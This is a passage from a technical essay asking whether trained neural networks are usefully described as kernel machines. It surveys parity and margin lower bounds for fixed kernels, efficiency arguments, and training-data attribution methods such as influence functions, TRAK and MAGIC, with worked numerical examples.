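For a fixed kernel and m stored inputs, the sums over these inputs form a space of at most m dimensions. A parity's captured share is 1 minus the average squared error of its best approximation in that space. By Pythagoras's theorem, the shares of all the parities add up to exactly 1 for a one-dimensional space, and so to at most m for this space. The average share over the 2ⁿ parities is therefore at most m/2ⁿ.

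A case with two bits can be checked by hand. There are four inputs and four parities, namely the constant 1, the first bit, the second bit and their product. Let the kernel be 1 for identical inputs and halve for each bit that differs, as a Gaussian kernel of a certain width does. With (1, 1) as the only stored input, the shares are 81% for the constant, 9% for each single bit and 1% for the product, which add up to 100%. A different kernel could divide the total differently but couldn't increase it.

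With 30 bits and a million stored examples, the share captured, averaged over all 2³⁰ parities, is at most 10⁶/2³⁰, or just under 0.1%. A kernel that multiplies one parity's values at the two inputs captures all of that parity with a single example. It captures nothing of the other 1,073,741,823 because it can only produce multiples of that one parity.

In *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, Hsu (2025) gives a short proof of a more general result and applies it to parities. To guarantee an average squared error of at most ε on every parity of n bits, a kernel method needs at least (1 − ε)2ⁿ examples. For 30 bits and an error of 0.1, that is about 966 million of the 1.07 billion possible inputs. The bound holds even if the method chooses which inputs to have labelled, provided it chooses them before seeing any labels.

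Other methods benefit greatly from choosing their inputs. Suppose a learner asks for the labels of the 30 inputs that have a single −1, each in a different position. Each label is −1 exactly when that position belongs to the set, so these 30 examples determine the whole function. A kernel machine with a fixed kernel and the same examples captures on average at most about three millionths of one per cent of the function. Hsu points to more elaborate methods that work even when some labels are wrong.

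Warmuth and Vishwanathan (2005), in *Leaving the Span*, had found the same limit for a table of inputs and targets equivalent to the parities. After a learner has stored k of the N possible inputs, its squared error averaged over all targets is at least 1 − k/N. This holds even if the learner chooses the kernel after seeing those inputs, as long as it uses the same kernel for every target. A lookup table that gives the right labels for stored inputs and 0 for the rest reaches this limit. So, averaged over all parities, no kernel chosen without the labels has lower error than memorisation.

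Warmuth and Vishwanathan also describe an algorithm that learns the same targets from few examples by multiplying its weights instead of adding examples to them. But it needs a separate weight for every feature, and for harder problems the number of weights grows exponentially. A kernel machine avoids handling the features one by one but needs more examples. "Efficient" can therefore mean using few examples or little computation, and a method may do only one of these.

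### Margins

The parity result covers the worst kind of target. In *Limitations of Learning Via Embeddings in Euclidean Half Spaces*, Ben-David, Eiron and Simon (2002) ask how well a kernel can serve a smaller family of yes-or-no functions that the learner knows beforehand. A kernel maps each input to a point in some space, scaled here so that no point is more than 1 from the origin. A support vector machine separates the yes points from the no points with a flat boundary, and the margin γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. The margin matters because an old theorem guarantees that, if the boundary passes through the origin, a perceptron makes at most 1/γ² mistakes before it has learned the function.

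The lookup-table kernel gives each of N inputs its own dimension, and its margin is 1/√N. For a million inputs the margin is 0.001, and the theorem's bound is a million mistakes, one for every input. Ben-David and colleagues describe this kernel as one extreme; the other is a kernel made from the labels. Neither generalises usefully, and in practice people choose kernels somewhere in between, using what they know about the problem.

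Yet for the vast majority of families, no kernel in between is much better than the lookup table. Ben-David and colleagues prove this for families of N functions on N inputs, even when the VC dimension is small. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. When it is small, a learner can generalise from few examples by picking any function in the family that fits them, but putting the problem into a kernel machine destroys this guarantee.

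The proof mostly works by counting, so it shows that badly behaved families are common but not whether they arise in practice. The paper acknowledges that if most of the important families had good kernels, the rest wouldn't matter. Some important families do have good kernels, such as the rules that answer yes when certain bits have certain values. Still, the claim that one kernel serves a whole family with a large margin is substantial rather than trivial, because it is false of most families.

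### Networks that learn what fixed kernels cannot

Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, separate networks from kernel machines using a family of tasks, each depending on the parity of a different set of bits. They prove that no linear method on features fixed in advance can approximate the whole family unless the number of features or the size of the weights is exponential. This covers kernel machines whose kernel doesn't depend on the task. They also prove that a large enough network trained by gradient descent reaches a small error on every task in the family.

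The input distribution matters a great deal. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) reviews later work with the same pattern, in which networks learn parities when the inputs have some structure, and methods that can't learn features, such as those based on a fixed tangent kernel, do worse. Hsu notes that nobody knows any efficient method for learning parities from uniformly random inputs with occasional wrong labels, and that researchers conjecture none exists.

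These results don't contradict Domingos's formula, because the path kernel depends on the labels and so can differ for each parity. The arguments that kernel machines are limited, including the parity bound, concern kernels that stay the same whatever the target is. So a trained network isn't subject to those limits just because it is a kernel machine in Domingos's sense.

### Mental images and the time they take

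Psychologists argued about a similar problem in the 1970s. Some thought that people represent objects in a format like a picture, and others thought the format was more like sentences. In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that behaviour alone can't decide between these views. Suppose that in one theory the mind stores pictures and rotates them. In a rival theory, the mind could store descriptions, turn each into a picture when needed, rotate it, and turn the result back into a description. Both theories predict the same answers to every question.

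His critics replied that the two theories may predict different speeds or memory demands. The time people take to judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles rises almost linearly with the difference between the angles. We should expect this if the mind rotates a picture. Defenders of the rival theory have to specify how long its translations take and where the mind keeps both formats. They can choose speeds that fit the measurements, but then they have fitted the theory to the data, much as someone builds a kernel from a function.

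With networks, the same evidence is easier to collect. Unlike an ordinary kernel machine, a trained network takes no longer to answer after training on more examples, and a layer with 1.7 × 10⁷ numbers can't hold 8 × 10¹⁶. Without interpreting the network's insides, such measurements can rule out a mechanism that runs through a list of training examples, but not one that uses a small summary of them.

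### Inefficient descriptions can be true

An obvious objection is that a description may be correct even if using it takes a lot of computation. Aaronson discusses the expression "the first prime larger than 2^43112609 − 1", where 2^43112609 − 1 was the largest known prime when he wrote. The expression identifies exactly one prime, but we hesitate to call it a known prime because nobody has an efficient method that is guaranteed to find its digits. Likewise, the memory form of a layer describes exactly what the layer does, but it takes too much computation to be useful for getting answers.

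The kernel or memory description can also be better for a different purpose, such as finding which training inputs score highest for a query, because the finished matrix doesn't contain that information.

A system also doesn't always work in the most efficient way available. A program that tests whether numbers are prime by trial division is very slow for large numbers, and much faster methods exist, so we would be wrong to assume that it uses the most efficient method for its function. We can rule out a mechanism that needs more time or memory than the system has, but a mechanism's efficiency is not evidence that the system uses it.

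The amount of computation a function takes also depends on how its input is encoded. If whole numbers came as lists of their prime factors, the primality kernel would take very little computation, since a prime has only one factor in its list. Aaronson answers the same worry about waterfalls by arguing that any statement of a problem already commits us to a form of input, and that a form containing the solution changes the problem. This matters for networks because the last layer is often linear, and so is a dot-product memory of the vectors that reach it, which takes little computation. But the earlier layers turn a photograph into one of those vectors, and they may do most of the computation needed to recognise it.

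Another difficulty is that complexity theory describes how the time and memory a computation needs grow with the length of its input, while a trained network is a single finite function. Aaronson raises this difficulty with chess, where perfect play on an ordinary board might take around 10⁶⁰ steps, which technically counts as efficient because it is a constant. He replies that such constants are rarely large enough in practice to make the theory misleading. For a network, one can also avoid the difficulty by counting the actual stored numbers and multiplications, as in the table above.

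The most serious problem for Domingos's defenders is that the network's own description is the more efficient one. By the standard of efficiency, the layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which takes 1.7 × 10⁷ multiplications, rather than comparing it with every stored pair, which takes 8 × 10¹⁶. Defenders can avoid the triviality objection by accepting only kernels that take little compute and short lists of examples, but they must then also reject the path kernel and the memory form.

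Some philosophers would go further and say that a small network that answers well must do more than look up answers. Critics of Searle have argued similarly that a lookup table for conversation could not fit in the universe, so a compact program that converses like a person must contain representations of abstract concepts and capacities for reasoning. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but declines to endorse it, because whether a program is conscious would then depend on the difference between polynomial and exponential complexity.

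Shalizi proposes an experiment that bears on the more modest version of the claim. Lempel-Ziv compression, the basis of programs such as gzip, builds a dictionary of sequences that recur in a text, and this dictionary can be used to generate new text. He suggests giving such a program as much memory as a large language model, training it on the same text and comparing the two. In theory its predictions should become as good as any method's with enough text, though nobody knows whether the whole web is enough. The closest attempt he has found used ordinary gzip, without the larger memory. If the dictionary did as well as the network, a small size and good predictions would be compatible with looking up stored fragments. If it did much worse, that would be evidence that the network uses its memory more efficiently than it would by storing pieces of its training text.

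## Whether the weights predict what happens when an example is removed

Chalmers objected that Putnam's mapping covered only what the rock did, not what it would have done in other circumstances. We can ask the same of a sum over stored examples. If its terms correctly predict how a network's output would differ had a training example been left out or labeled differently, the sum is informative about the network, however contrived its kernel looks.

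This reply connects Chalmers's condition to separate research on how removing training data affects a model. Researchers mostly study this to explain a model's mistakes, find mislabelled examples or choose better data, but they have also worked out how to measure whether predictions of these effects are right.

### Removing an example from a kernel machine

If we remove the 7 from the primality machine, the sum is empty and the machine outputs 0 for every number. The program that computes the same function by trial division doesn't store the 7, so it still classifies 97 as prime. A wrong label would also change the machine but not the program. If the 7 had been labelled as not prime, fitting the machine to that label would give the 7 a weight of 0, and the machine would again output 0 for every number.

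However, the sum predicts correctly for a different system with the same function. The earlier model f(x) = w·h(x), trained on the number 7, has a built-in test for primes, h. Without the 7, w would have stayed at 0, and the model would output 0 for every number, as the sum predicts. The removal test can therefore distinguish two systems that compute the same function.

Ordinary kernel machines pass the test only if we refit them. In the two-point Gaussian example, the stored inputs 0 and 1 have weights of about −0.43 and 1.16. Deleting the term at 0 leaves a machine that gives about 1.16 at x = 1. Refitting to the remaining example changes that example's weight to 1, so the output there is 1, the same as before the removal. At x = 0.5, the full machine gives 0.57, deletion gives 0.90 and refitting gives 0.78. Deletion exaggerates the change because the weight of 1.16 was fitted together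 with the weight of −0.43.

We can calculate the effect of refitting from the old weights. Let g be the machine refitted without the stored input xᵢ. Both f and g reproduce the labels at all the other stored inputs, so f − g is 0 there. The weight of K(x, xᵢ) in f − g is aᵢ, because g does not use xᵢ. Therefore

f(x) − g(x) = aᵢ(K(x, xᵢ) − M(x)),

where M is the sum over the other stored inputs that equals K(·, xᵢ) at each of them. For the input 0, M(x) is 0.37K(x, 1). At x = 0.5, the bracket is 0.78 − 0.37 × 0.78 ≈ 0.49, and multiplying by −0.43 gives −0.21, which is the difference between 0.57 and 0.78. So the weight does predict what removal does, but only after we subtract the part of the kernel that the other stored examples can supply.

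Changing a label is simpler because the weights solve linear equations, so the output is linear in the labels. Changing the label at x = 0 from 0 to 1 raises the output at x = 0.5 by 0.57, whatever the other label is.

### Removing an example from a path-kernel sum

Deleting one example's contribution from Domingos's formula leaves the other contributions unchanged, but retraining without the example changes them. Bell and colleagues point out that the gradients on the training data both enter the sum and determine the path the parameters take.

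Take the model f(x) = wx, with w starting at 0, and a training set that contains the input 1 with label 1 twice. Training brings w to 1. The two copies always have the same error signal, so each contributes 0.5 to the output at x = 1. Subtracting one contribution from the output leaves 0.5. But if we retrain without one copy, the other still brings w to 1, only more slowly, so the output stays at 1. The two results differ even though the model's tangent kernel is constant.

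No way of dividing the output between the two copies would make the formula predict single removals. The two contributions must add up to the output, which is 1, but removing either copy alone does not change the output, so both contributions would have to be 0.

Removing an example can also have a large effect on an output even if the example's contribution to it is 0. Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, that start at 0, and its output is u for the input A and uv for the input B. We train it on A with label 1 until u = 1, and then on B with label 1 until uv = 1. During the training on A, v stays at 0 and so does the output at B, so A contributes nothing to that output. But without A, training on B would begin with both parameters at 0. The gradient of uv is 0 there, so the parameters would never change, and the output at B would stay at 0 instead of reaching 1.

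### Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK

Data attribution traces a model's outputs back to its training examples. The most direct method is to retrain the model without each example in turn, which takes one run per example. Training also involves chance, such as random starting parameters, so one run per example isn't enough. An experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) that removes only 50 examples, one at a time, uses 2,550 training runs of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Each of 50 random seeds needs one run on the full data and 50 runs with an example missing.

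Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to machine-learning models in 2017, avoid the retraining. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, set out the derivation. We multiply one example's loss by a weight and calculate how fast the best-fitting parameters move as the weight changes slightly. We then assume they keep moving at that rate until the weight reaches 0, which amounts to removing the example. The estimated change in the output at a query is

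∇f · H⁻¹∇L,

where ∇f is the gradient of the output at the query, ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the removed example, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss.

For example, let f(x) = wx, and let the training set contain the input 1 twice, with the labels 0 and 2. If the loss is half the squared error, the best w is 1. The gradient of the loss on the example labelled 2 is 1 − 2 = −1, and the Hessian of the total loss is 2, so the formula predicts that removing this example changes w by −0.5. The actual change is −1, from 1 to 0. The error shrinks as the data grow, and with 100 examples at the same input it would be 1% of the actual change. If both labels were 1, each gradient would be 0 and the formula would correctly predict no change, whereas the path-kernel sum suggests a fall of 0.5.

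This formula assumes that a single setting of the parameters is best and that training has reached it. Neural networks break these assumptions because engineers usually stop training earlier, and many settings may fit equally well. Bae and colleagues add that influence functions can't account for when an example appeared in training, which matters for models trained in several stages.

TracIn (Pruthi et al., 2020) instead uses a few copies of the network saved during training. For each copy, it takes the dot product of the loss gradients at the query and the training example, then adds up the results. This roughly approximates the contributions in Domingos's formula, so it gives wrong estimates for repeated examples in the same way.

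*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses the kernel description directly. It approximates the trained network by a kernel machine based on the network's gradients, then applies a standard formula for the effect of removing a training example from a simple classifier. It predicted the outputs of retrained models much better than TracIn or influence functions did. It was about as accurate as datamodels, which fit a score for each example to the outputs of thousands of retrained models, and 100 to 1,000 times faster.

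Approximating the network with a model that is linear in its parameters is one way to give the kernel description content, since the approximation could have failed. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses TRAK's steps for models with fewer parameters than examples. The linear approximation introduces substantial error, though TRAK can still tell highly influential examples from unimportant ones.

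### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues also introduced the usual measure of success, the linear datamodeling score. Researchers calculate it as follows:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training set, all of the same size, such as half of it.
2. Retrain the model on each subset, usually several times with different random seeds, and record its average output at a query.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset to get a predicted output.
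4. Rank the subsets by predicted output and by actual output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.
5. Repeat this for many queries and average the results.

Suppose the predictions for four subsets are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the retrained models give 1.1, 1.0, 1.9 and 2.5. The rankings differ only in the order of the first two subsets, so the rank correlation is 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random predictions score about 0.

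Because the score uses only ranks, multiplying every prediction by 10 leaves it the same. A method can therefore get a perfect score while being badly wrong about how much the output changes.

The score also assumes that the effects of examples add up. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives a case with four groups of training data in which the output is 1 if the training set includes group 1 or 2 and also includes group 3 or 4, and 0 otherwise. Removing any one group from the full set has no effect, but removing groups 1 and 2 together changes the output from 1 to 0. If the four groups have equal scores, the predicted output is the same for every pair, although training on groups 1 and 3 gives 1 and training on groups 1 and 2 gives 0.

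Randomness in training lowers the score even for a perfect method. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measure this randomness for ResNet-9, a small image network, trained on CIFAR-10. The variance of the model's output between runs on the same subset is typically 3.43 times the variance of its average output between subsets. They show that when the output is averaged over R runs per subset, the remaining noise divides the ordinary correlation by √(1 + 3.43/R), so a perfect method would get about 0.47 with one run and 0.77 with five. They correct for this by estimating the noise from a few repeated runs and subtracting it.

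### Following the whole training run

Another group of methods, called unrolled differentiation, calculates how a slight change in an example's weight would alter the parameters at the step where the example appears, and how that would alter every later step. These methods therefore include the example's effect on what the network later learns from other examples, which path-kernel sums leave out.

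Exact unrolling used to need too much memory for large models because it requires the parameters from every training step. SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as statistically constant within each. In their experiments, SOURCE needed only six saved copies of the network.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the derivative exactly by running backwards through training and recomputing earlier states when needed. They also fix the starting parameters and the order of the data, and predict how that particular run would have turned out with some examples missing, instead of predicting the average output over many random seeds. Identical data then always produce the same model, so there is no need to average over seeds.

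The table gives the scores for exact influence and for methods that need less compute, all in the same tests. EK-FAC and TrackStar approximate influence functions. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called SPELL to estimate influence scores for 500 queries from 50 backward passes through training, where the exact method needs 500.

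| Test | Exact influence | Cheaper methods |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 1% of examples removed (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, a language model, fine-tuned on instructions, 1% removed (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 0.97 | No better than guessing |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText (Quirke and colleagues) | 0.983 | SOURCE 0.387, EK-FAC 0.257, TrackStar 0.184 |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 1% removed (Chen and colleagues) | 0.909 | SPELL 0.34 |
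| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 5% removed (Chen and colleagues) | 0.778 | SPELL 0.27 |
| Language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on TinyStories, 1% removed (Chen and colleagues) | 0.995 | SPELL 0.39 |
| The same language model, 5% removed (Chen and colleagues) | 0.996 | SPELL 0.39 |

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) obtained the WikiText result in *Bergson*, using a separate implementation of the method that they checked against 400 retrained models. Ilyas and Engstrom's own predictions also had the right size, but the two had to rescale the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC to plot them on the same graph.

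These scores aren't comparable with those from the older version of the test, in which researchers retrain each model on half the data and average over random seeds. On that version, Vary and colleagues report 0.464 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, using EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models.

The language-model results cover only fine-tuning. In the TinyStories test, Chen and colleagues traced outputs to 2,048 passages of 512 tokens each, and held fixed everything the model had learned before. Calculating exact influence takes three to five times as much computation as the training run for each query. It also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the examples' weights have steady effects. Ilyas and Engstrom say that many standard training procedures are not smooth, although engineers can often modify them to make them smooth.

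### What a high score shows

A high score is evidence that a list of numbers, one for each training example, correctly predicts how the outputs would have differed if the model had trained on less data. The predictions could have been wrong, and those from methods that use less compute often were.

But any learner whose outputs depend smoothly on its data should get a good score if we remove few enough examples. Every smooth function is close to a straight line over small changes, so the effects of removing examples approximately add up. Ilyas and Engstrom's scores are close to 1 when they remove 1% of the examples and fall when they remove 20%, a drop they attribute to this straight-line approximation. So accurate influence scores do not by themselves make a network a memory. It is more informative to know which examples have high influence scores and how much data one can remove before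 the predictions fail.

Exact influence also misses some effects of removing an example completely. In the model with the outputs u and uv, training on A brings u to 1 whether A's weight is 0.5, 1 or 2, so the derivative with respect to that weight is 0. Only a weight of 0 stops the model from learning B. A high score on random removals suggests such cases have little effect on the average, but it doesn't rule them out for a particular example.

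The influence scores also need not add up to the model's output, as the terms of a kernel machine do, because they describe changes in the output. In the model trained on two copies of one example, both scores are 0 while the output is 1.

### Why influence is not retrieval

Even perfect influence scores describe how a network was trained, not how it answers a query. The two linear layers reached the same weights, (2, 1), although one was trained on the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the other on the single input (2, 1). If the first layer had never seen (1, 1), its output for the query (0.5, 0.2) would have been 0.5 instead of 1.2. The second layer never saw (1, 1), so there is nothing to remove. The finished layers are identical, so they answer every query the same way despite their different influence scores.

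An example can have a large influence even when the network doesn't store it. The model with the built-in test for primes learned nothing without the 7, but training on 13 instead would have given it the same parameter, w = 1.

If a passage appears a thousand times in the training text, a language model may be able to recite it word for word, yet removing one copy may make almost no difference. A test for memorisation that removes one example at a time would miss this case, even though it is one of the clearest. Removing all the copies together would reveal it.

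Researchers already evaluate influence and retrieval separately. Park and colleagues warn that the visual similarity of two images doesn't fully capture how much one affects a model's answer about the other. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) contrasts the linear datamodeling score with retrieval benchmarks, which test whether a method ranks the documents that support a fact above the rest. Its own benchmark trains models on invented facts, so the only possible sources are the documents that state them. Quirke and colleagues provide a separate test of whether attribution scores can identify the training data that logically entail a statement. Both tests measure whether a researcher can use the scores to find the right documents, not whether the network looks anything up.
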